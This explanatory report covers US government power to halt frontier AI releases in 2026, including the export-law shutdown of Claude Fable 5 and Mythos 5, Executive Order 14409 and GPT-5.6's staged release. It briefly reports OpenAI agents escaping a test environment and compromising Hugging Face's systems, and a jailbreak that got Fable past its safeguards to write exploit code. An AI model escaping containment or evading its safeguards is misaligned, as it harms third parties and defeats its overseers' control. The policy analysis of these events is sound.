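# Government Power to Halt Frontier AI Releases, and What Common Safety Standards Would Do to Release Decisions

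## What pausing a frontier model means, and the legal tools for it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. People use them to write software, do research and run long tasks with little supervision, and the same skills make some of them good at finding and exploiting security holes in other people's computers. In June 2026 the US government used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, and it asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models. "Pausing" a model can mean several things, and a government can bring about a pause in several ways.

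"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers usually rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion). US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The European rule is in force, but the American one no longer is (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for an international pause mechanism, points out that regulators can measure compute objectively and act on it early, whereas tests for dangerous abilities miss failures that nobody thought to test for.

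Training compute is a poor measure of a model's danger, and it is getting worse. A model can make up for less training by working longer on each question once it is in use. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts, which would put the second model under both thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year. Ansari would keep the thresholds only as a first screen, which seems right, because they can help a regulator decide which developers to look at but are little help in deciding which model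 to stop.

The alternative is to define the frontier by what models can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. It also notes that a specialised model could score badly on general tests and still be dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that developers' own safety frameworks also set thresholds by capability. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government's current review scheme, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to designate a model as a "covered frontier model".

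### How a model reaches its users

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers it has learned. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Most leading developers keep theirs on servers that they or a cloud company control, and sell access to the model. Customers can use it through an app such as ChatGPT or connect other software to it through a programming interface, or API. A developer can open these channels separately. During its preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI offered the model to selected organisations through the API and a coding tool, but not through ChatGPT.

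A developer can switch off a hosted model quickly because every request passes through servers it can close. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred foreign nationals from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

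Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and a later order to the developer does not affect those copies. Orders to delete a model raise a related problem, which Perez (2026) describes in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how authorities halt dangerous systems. The US Federal Trade Commission has issued such orders against companies that built face-recognition systems on improperly collected photographs, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that a model is gone, so the orders rely on the company's sworn statement. An order to stop an open-weight model therefore has little effect unless it comes before publication. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes states that value this permanence and treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American leverage.

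Perez points out that even after a hosted model is shut off, an agent it was directing (a program that acts through other software) may still carry out instructions already issued. The shutdown also does not undo payments already made or recall messages already sent.

### Four things a government might stop

The earliest stage a government can halt is training. Stopping there prevents the weights from existing, but it comes before anyone can test the finished model. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large computing clusters that the authorities can monitor, and models below the threshold stay harmless. The first condition would fail if developers spread training over many small clusters.

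Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without any release. A ban on release does not restrict internal use, which is not obviously safer than release. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. According to Perez, 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI voluntarily paused internal work on a model called Astra that did not meet tightened security controls. Development continued in isolated environments.

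Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company, and it can be limited or general. In a staged release, a few chosen users get the model before the public does. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice to OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. The recent wave began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners (Willison, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

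General release opens the model to the public. It can run alongside a release limited to vetted organisations, because a developer can apply different safeguards to the same weights. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one underlying model sold to everyone as Fable 5.2 and, with fewer restrictions, to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.2. A government can therefore stop one release and allow the other. On 26 June the Commerce Department let listed organisations return to Mythos 5, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), while the public version remained unavailable for several more days.

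### The legal tools

The table lists eight tools in rough order of strength, from a request that a company may refuse to a rule that nothing may go on the market without permission.

| Tool | What it does | Who decides | When a court looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Officials ask a developer to delay or narrow a release. | The developer | Usually never, since there is no order to review |
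| Contract or procurement pressure | A government customer writes conditions into its contracts or shuts a supplier out. | The purchasing department | Afterwards, if the company sues |
| Duty to disclose | A law makes developers publish safety information or report incidents. | The legislature sets the duty; the developer still decides on release | There is no stop to review; courts hear penalty cases |
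| Export licence | The government forbids transfers abroad, or to foreign nationals, without a licence. | In the US, the Commerce Department | Afterwards |
| Emergency order | An agency suspends a particular model because of an urgent danger. | The agency | Afterwards |
| Recall | A regulator makes a provider withdraw a model already on the market. | The regulator; in the EU, the European Commission | Afterwards |
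| Court injunction | A judge orders a party to stop. | The court, when an agency or private claimant asks | Before the stop |
| Licensing (preclearance) | No one may release a model until an authority approves it. | The licensing authority | Afterwards, if the applicant challenges a refusal |

Even the softest tools have delayed releases. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the GPT-5.6 request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. A White House official later insisted that no such permission "is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). That was formally true, but a request carries more weight when the official making it has stronger tools available. The government had already labelled Anthropic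 a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and RUSI's commentary observes that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse.

Disclosure laws are firmer but narrower. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, but Perez reads neither as giving anyone authority to interrupt a model.

The export tool behind the June halt was an "is informed" letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for a named item. Harvard Law Review describes it as a secret letter, issued without warning. It belongs with the other agency powers in Perez's classification. An agency's stop order takes effect without a judge's approval, and courts review it only afterwards. The US aviation regulator used an emergency power of this kind in 2019 to ground the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second crash, before any finding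 of cause. To get an injunction, an applicant has to persuade a judge first, and the US Supreme Court has held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough.

American law uses both arrangements, sometimes for similar dangers. A workplace-safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can warn people and recommend that the government go to court. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, where a lawsuit is not practicable. The United States has not chosen between these arrangements for AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments across several jurisdictions and found binding stopping requirements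 in only seven. The one American law among them concerns the labelling of AI-generated content.

Licensing is the strongest tool because it bars a developer from releasing a model until the authority approves it, whereas every other tool allows release until someone intervenes. Tech Policy Press reported that some US officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. President Trump then put off signing a broader order in May (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed in June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), offers voluntary review and states that it does not authorise licensing.

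### One model or every developer

A government uses a power to stop one model when that model poses a particular danger, and it needs evidence about that model to do so. A common standard is a general set of safety requirements that binds every covered developer before release. Legislators or regulators write it before they know which future models it will have to cover, and developers can plan for it.

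People who propose a power to halt models often propose common safety standards too, since each is weak alone. If officials can halt a model without published grounds, a developer cannot know in advance what would trigger an order, and a rival with a similar product may escape one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards), and asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers". RUSI's commentary likewise argues that without a common standard, each company negotiates with the government on its own. A standard without a power to halt is weak because a model may meet every requirement and then turn out to be dangerous in a way the drafters missed, and a fine after the fact does not take it off the market.

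In September 2026, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that combined a duty of care for AI firms, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. A bill could include either the duty or the blocking power without the other. Someone who distrusts official discretion could accept a published standard but refuse the power to block models, while someone who expects any written standard to be out of date within a year might want the reverse. Congress has not yet settled the question. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* describes kill-switch bills still in committee and members already looking to the Congress that convenes in January.

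### Timeline, April to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners. | Willison |
| 21 May | Trump postpones signing a broader AI order. | Mitchell |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409. | Federal Register |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners. | Anthropic |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both; Anthropic disables them for all. | Anthropic |
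| 25 June | News breaks that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. | Axios |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. | Axios |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again. | Axios |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the export controls. | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide. | Anthropic |
| 8 July | Axios reports the end of the limits on GPT-5.6. | Axios |
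| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. | Perez |
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. | Roll Call |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces limits on internal work with Astra. | Perez |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for pacing AI development; three rival heads agree. | Perez |
| 14 September | The press reports the Senate draft with a power to block models. | Stan |
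| 29 September | Trump and six companies' executives sign a voluntary safety accord. | Perez |
| Early December | Kill-switch bills remain in committee. | Newsweek |

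## The 18-day halt of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under US export law

Anthropic launched one model in two versions on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, which had the safeguards on hacking work removed, went to the security companies and infrastructure operators in Project Glasswing, who already had access to Mythos Preview. Three days later, an export order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch both versions off for everyone, and the controls lasted until 30 June. The US government had never before used export law to withdraw a commercial AI product from the market, and it is still unclear whether the law allows this.

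### From launch to shutdown

Fable's main defence was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for signs of misuse. When one flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it had tuned the classifiers to risk blocking harmless requests rather than miss harmful ones. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a brief test.

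Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had some reason to believe it. According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the finding reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

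The two sides still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. When Anthropic later tested the same material on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and Commerce published no evaluation with its order that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's results. The comparisons show that little of value got past the safeguards this time, but an official might have cared more that anything got past them at all, given what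 the underlying model could do.

Sacks and Anthropic also disagree on whether the company had a fair chance to fix the problem. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to repair the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and it called the order a misunderstanding. Six days after the order, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask when officials had first raised their concerns and whether anyone had invited Anthropic to pause voluntarily (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

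Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the evening of 12 June. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, explained how to apply for a licence, and set no end date for the restrictions. He cited the laws he relied on but gave no other basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report.

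Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop essentially every new frontier release. It still said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute, and later turned this position into a draft bill.

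Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking capabilities. But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which makes simple retaliation less convincing, though that was a request rather than an order.

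### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

US export rules define a "foreign person" as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the US, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Lutnick's order therefore restricted access according to users' legal status, and blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied it. The order barred a French engineer working in Seattle from using the models. It did not obviously bar an American on holiday in Paris, although it also restricted sending the models abroad.

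Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time and had little other information for determining it. A corporate customer's billing address does not show its employees' nationalities, and many requests do not come from a person logging in. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned clients that their sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents might be sending requests to the models through the API on behalf of foreign staff. Even a passport check on every Anthropic account would have missed those staff.

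With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have restored access for customers willing to vouch for their users, but the order took effect at once and carried criminal penalties. Wrongly giving even one user access would have broken the law, and that risk is enough to explain why Anthropic shut out everyone. Reddie suggests in passing that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it did make the order's effects visible to every customer.

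The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on staff might deny model access to some of the researchers best placed to fix the flaw.

### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the talks soon became daily. Fortune (2026) reported that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed the government's security concerns. The criteria for addressing them were less clear, and the four House members had asked for the specifics and for the name of whoever would decide.

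On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Axios, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick found appropriate safeguards in place after his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach unintended users. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Because the letter approved organisations instead of individuals, listed companies did not have to sort their staff by nationality, which was the problem that had forced the shutdown.

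The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if the worry was who could use the model's hacking skills, since officials could vet a list of companies but not the public.

For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, according to the company, and it also flags more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, lists what Anthropic had agreed to in return:

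- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 came back more slowly. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to the wider group of domestic and foreign Glasswing partners, even though the licence requirement had ended.

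Only the new classifier dealt with the flaw that had started the dispute. The promises, which no statute required, cover Anthropic's future conduct, including with models it has not yet built. Anthropic gave more detail on its own offer, which included early government access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Much of this extended cooperation that was already under way. Still, Commerce had begun with a complaint about one jailbreak and ended up with a continuing say in later releases. According to Fortune, Lutnick's public explanation was that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which gives other developers little guidance.

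The government's technical judgement is also hard to reconstruct. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, testified about the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to another office in the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is right, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order, though they may have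 reached that view only after it was issued.

### What the halt cost users

The best-documented harms of the halt have no dollar estimate. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, said it lost the newest tool at the centre of its development overnight. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, so an order meant to reduce risk interrupted an ally's safety testing. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering defensive work, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

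Because of the shutdown, subscribers lost ten days of a fourteen-day launch offer that included Fable in Anthropic's paid plans at no extra charge from 9 to 22 June. When the model returned, Anthropic included it again until 7 July, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit.

Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout, which limited the damage for anyone who could switch, but switching took work. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every tool that might call the suspended models, and to check customer commitments and data-handling rules before sending the same work elsewhere. Programmers got more false alarms after the halt than before it, because of the classifier that helped to end it.

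### The two legal grounds

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. The June letter, which Bloomberg later published, shows that Lutnick relied on one provision of the act and one of the regulations.

The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A new kind of AI model is a natural candidate. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the section's interagency and public-notice process, set out in § 4817(b)(2)(B), before it identified the two models as an emerging technology, and if not, what allowed it to skip that process.

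Kessler told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments review a company's application for an export licence, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal sign-off. Kessler may well be right about "is informed" letters, but that does not settle the members' question, which was about the statute's own procedure for emerging technologies.

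The second ground, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), gives BIS the power to send the letter. It applies to any item subject to the regulations if BIS finds an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or serve a military-intelligence purpose in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation would need.

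BIS has sent such letters for years, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says this use of an established tool is much broader than earlier ones. Lutnick cited a rule about the intelligence services of a few countries and applied it to every foreign person worldwide. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says it knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

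The government could answer that only a blanket rule would work, because a spy can open an account from anywhere, under any nationality. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to argue something like this. The argument depends on the safeguards being too weak to stop such a user, which the two sides dispute.

Even if Commerce wins on all of this, both provisions only let it require a licence for the export, re-export or transfer of a controlled item, so it must also show that the model is such an item. Mayer Brown says Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify any other item. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have put the weights of some advanced models on the control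 list, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### Does answering a prompt export a model?

Export ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the United States. A re-export is a further shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country.

Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague in the same office, the designs count as exported to India.

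The question then is what counts as a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not "reveal" the technology. Harvard Law Review interprets this to mean that a release requires the transfer of some part of the technology itself, typically source code.

When an engineer in Toronto asks Fable to repair a program, the request goes to Anthropic's servers, which run the model and send back text. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control in that exchange.

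The weights are the easiest to classify as technology, but they never leave the servers. A control on them would therefore apply to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle them, but not to the engineer in Toronto.

The model's answers do cross the border. If Fable wrote out the information someone needed to build controlled attack software, that text might itself be controlled technology, and the user would certainly have received it. Treating answers as the export comes closest to what officials seem to have feared, but it fits badly with the order they wrote. As Harvard Law Review points out, Lutnick put the licence requirement on the models themselves and named no category of answer. The order therefore also stopped answers that are not controlled technology, such as a repaired spreadsheet or a school essay.

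That leaves access to the running model, which the order stopped in practice. Commerce has not explained its reasoning publicly, but its best argument is probably distillation. Anthropic has warned repeatedly that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract Claude's abilities this way, and it built a classifier against distillation into Fable. Commerce could argue that if a rival can recover much of a model by questioning it often enough, selling the answers gradually hands over the technology. More broadly, Reddie observes that the weights stay in the United States while the capability becomes available everywhere. An export law that controls copies of the model but ignores unlimited use from abroad would miss much of what makes the model valuable to an adversary.

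This is a strong policy argument, but the existing rules give it little support. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The engineer in Toronto seems very much like the customer described in these opinions. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on the opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website when the firm wrote.

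A further obstacle applies to foreign users inside the United States. Programs exist as source code, which people write and read, and as object code, which machines run. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something like the source. Harvard Law Review compares this with distillation. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a chatbot's replies one. The comparison is limited because the exclusion covers only deemed exports, not object code sent abroad, but it still counts against the claim that sharing anything that allows reconstruction is a release.

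The risk of distillation also doesn't justify an order as broad as Lutnick's. Distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so preventing it might justify limits on bulk use or on customers tied to particular laboratories, but not barring a Canadian from asking even one question.

Congress had been working on the gap before the dispute began. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology from abroad. The bill was still pending as of 30 June, according to Mayer Brown. Opponents of the order argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had the power. That argument is fair but not decisive, because legislators sometimes put into law a power that an agency already claims.

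Anthropic might also have been able to use section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts published software, meaning software already disseminated widely. Harvard Law Review calls this exception plausible for Fable, but the fit seems doubtful because nobody outside Anthropic could obtain a copy of the model, even though anyone could use it. Mythos 5 was never open to the public. The exception suits open-weight models much better, and Reddie notes that these have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. A developer could therefore avoid export law by publishing a dangerous model's weights, which is the opposite of what a safety regulator would want.

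Other laws would not obviously have served Commerce better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but that act bars controls on "informational materials", a limit close to the free-speech objections critics have raised. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route within export law, in which BIS would publish a temporary control listing the technical features that concern it, so that every developer could see what was restricted.

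Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he was writing on 15 June, before the letter was public, and had to infer its legal basis. Harvard Law Review and Mayer Brown had seen the citations and were more doubtful, and their reading is better. Commerce has a good claim over the weights and an arguable one over certain dangerous answers. Its claim over ordinary use, which took the models off the market, is the weakest.

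### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the directive in court, but its customer Legion sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion is an American company, but some of its software developers are Canadians who work from Canada. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, the company asked the judge to set the directive aside and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement in the meantime.

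Legion's main claim is that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion relied on a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. Its argument under that act is essentially that using a model in the cloud is not a release of it. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that ground lost in such a fast-moving field cannot be regained, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Anthropic, which is not a party and was negotiating its product's return at the time, responded to news of the suit by thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly.

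The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. No ruling or dismissal has become public since. The withdrawal gave Legion what it most wanted and removed the order it had asked the court to block. American courts do not usually decide disputes that have ended, but Legion could argue that this one has not, because Lutnick expressly kept the right to reimpose the controls.

BIS has not changed its reading of the law. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward under an officially voluntary review scheme. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

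## US review by agreement: Executive Order 14409 and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

The voluntary scheme that Bera asked about grew out of private exchanges between the White House and AI developers in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, and in April it planned to extend access to roughly 70 companies and organisations. Lowenkron and Anderson reported on 30 April, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, that administration officials had told the company they disagreed with the plan. The officials reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without hampering the government's use of the model. There was also a security problem, since a small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

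The worry about computing power is unrelated to whether a model is dangerous. A government that is both a customer and a reviewer may want to narrow a release to protect its own supply of computing power. If it never publishes its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it acted mainly to protect that supply or to address a danger.

Developers were already letting the government test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked under agreements since 2024 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor. CAISI is the Commerce Department office that later examined Fable's safeguards. On 5 May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the older ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were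 still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. The agreements let CAISI test a model before release and suggest improvements, but the announcement mentions no power to hold a model back.

Shortly after the announcement went up, officials told CAISI to take it down because the White House was still working out its own order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios.

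### The order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign that order on 21 May, with technology executives invited to the Oval Office. Tillipman (2026) recounts in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The most prominent objection was that the order would slow American companies in the race with China. Critics also feared that a voluntary review could turn into licensing. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30 and kept a clause disclaiming any licensing requirement.

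Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, but Tillipman points out that the director can also decide without being asked.

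The framework also lets the developer of a covered model give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

The order's text in the Federal Register counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a period before release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does. The whole public delay of GPT-5.6 fell between partner access and public release, so the cut from 90 days to 30 would not have shortened it.

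The licensing clause in Executive Order 14409 says only that nothing "in this section" authorises the creation of a licensing requirement. A later section preserves any authority agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department relied on separate export powers for the Fable order, issued ten days later. A White House official therefore read too much into the clause in telling Axios that the executive order bars mandatory licensing or preclearance. So did the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which sees the Fable order as a stark contradiction of the executive order. A developer could not sue under the executive order even if officials ignored the clause, because the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

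The order does not mention CAISI, although the head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is among those consulted. A week after Trump signed it, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Tillipman thinks the government should have built on CAISI, with public standards and a confidential annex for classified threats. That seems better than leaving the decisive judgement to the NSA, because a company could then at least see the public standards it had to meet.

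### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the administration since before the Fable order. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, a source told Axios. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. The source said they did so because of its "Mythos-like" capability.

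Altman told staff the same day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026). When the preview opened on 26 June, he wrote on social media that it was "bad news" and that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others, but said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

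It is unclear how much control officials had over the list of customers. Altman spoke of approval, while OpenAI later described the process as sharing names and receiving feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In the announcement itself, OpenAI says only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. These accounts could all be true if officials seldom objected to anyone. They leave open whether OpenAI needed officials' permission or was only consulting them and could have served a customer over their objection.

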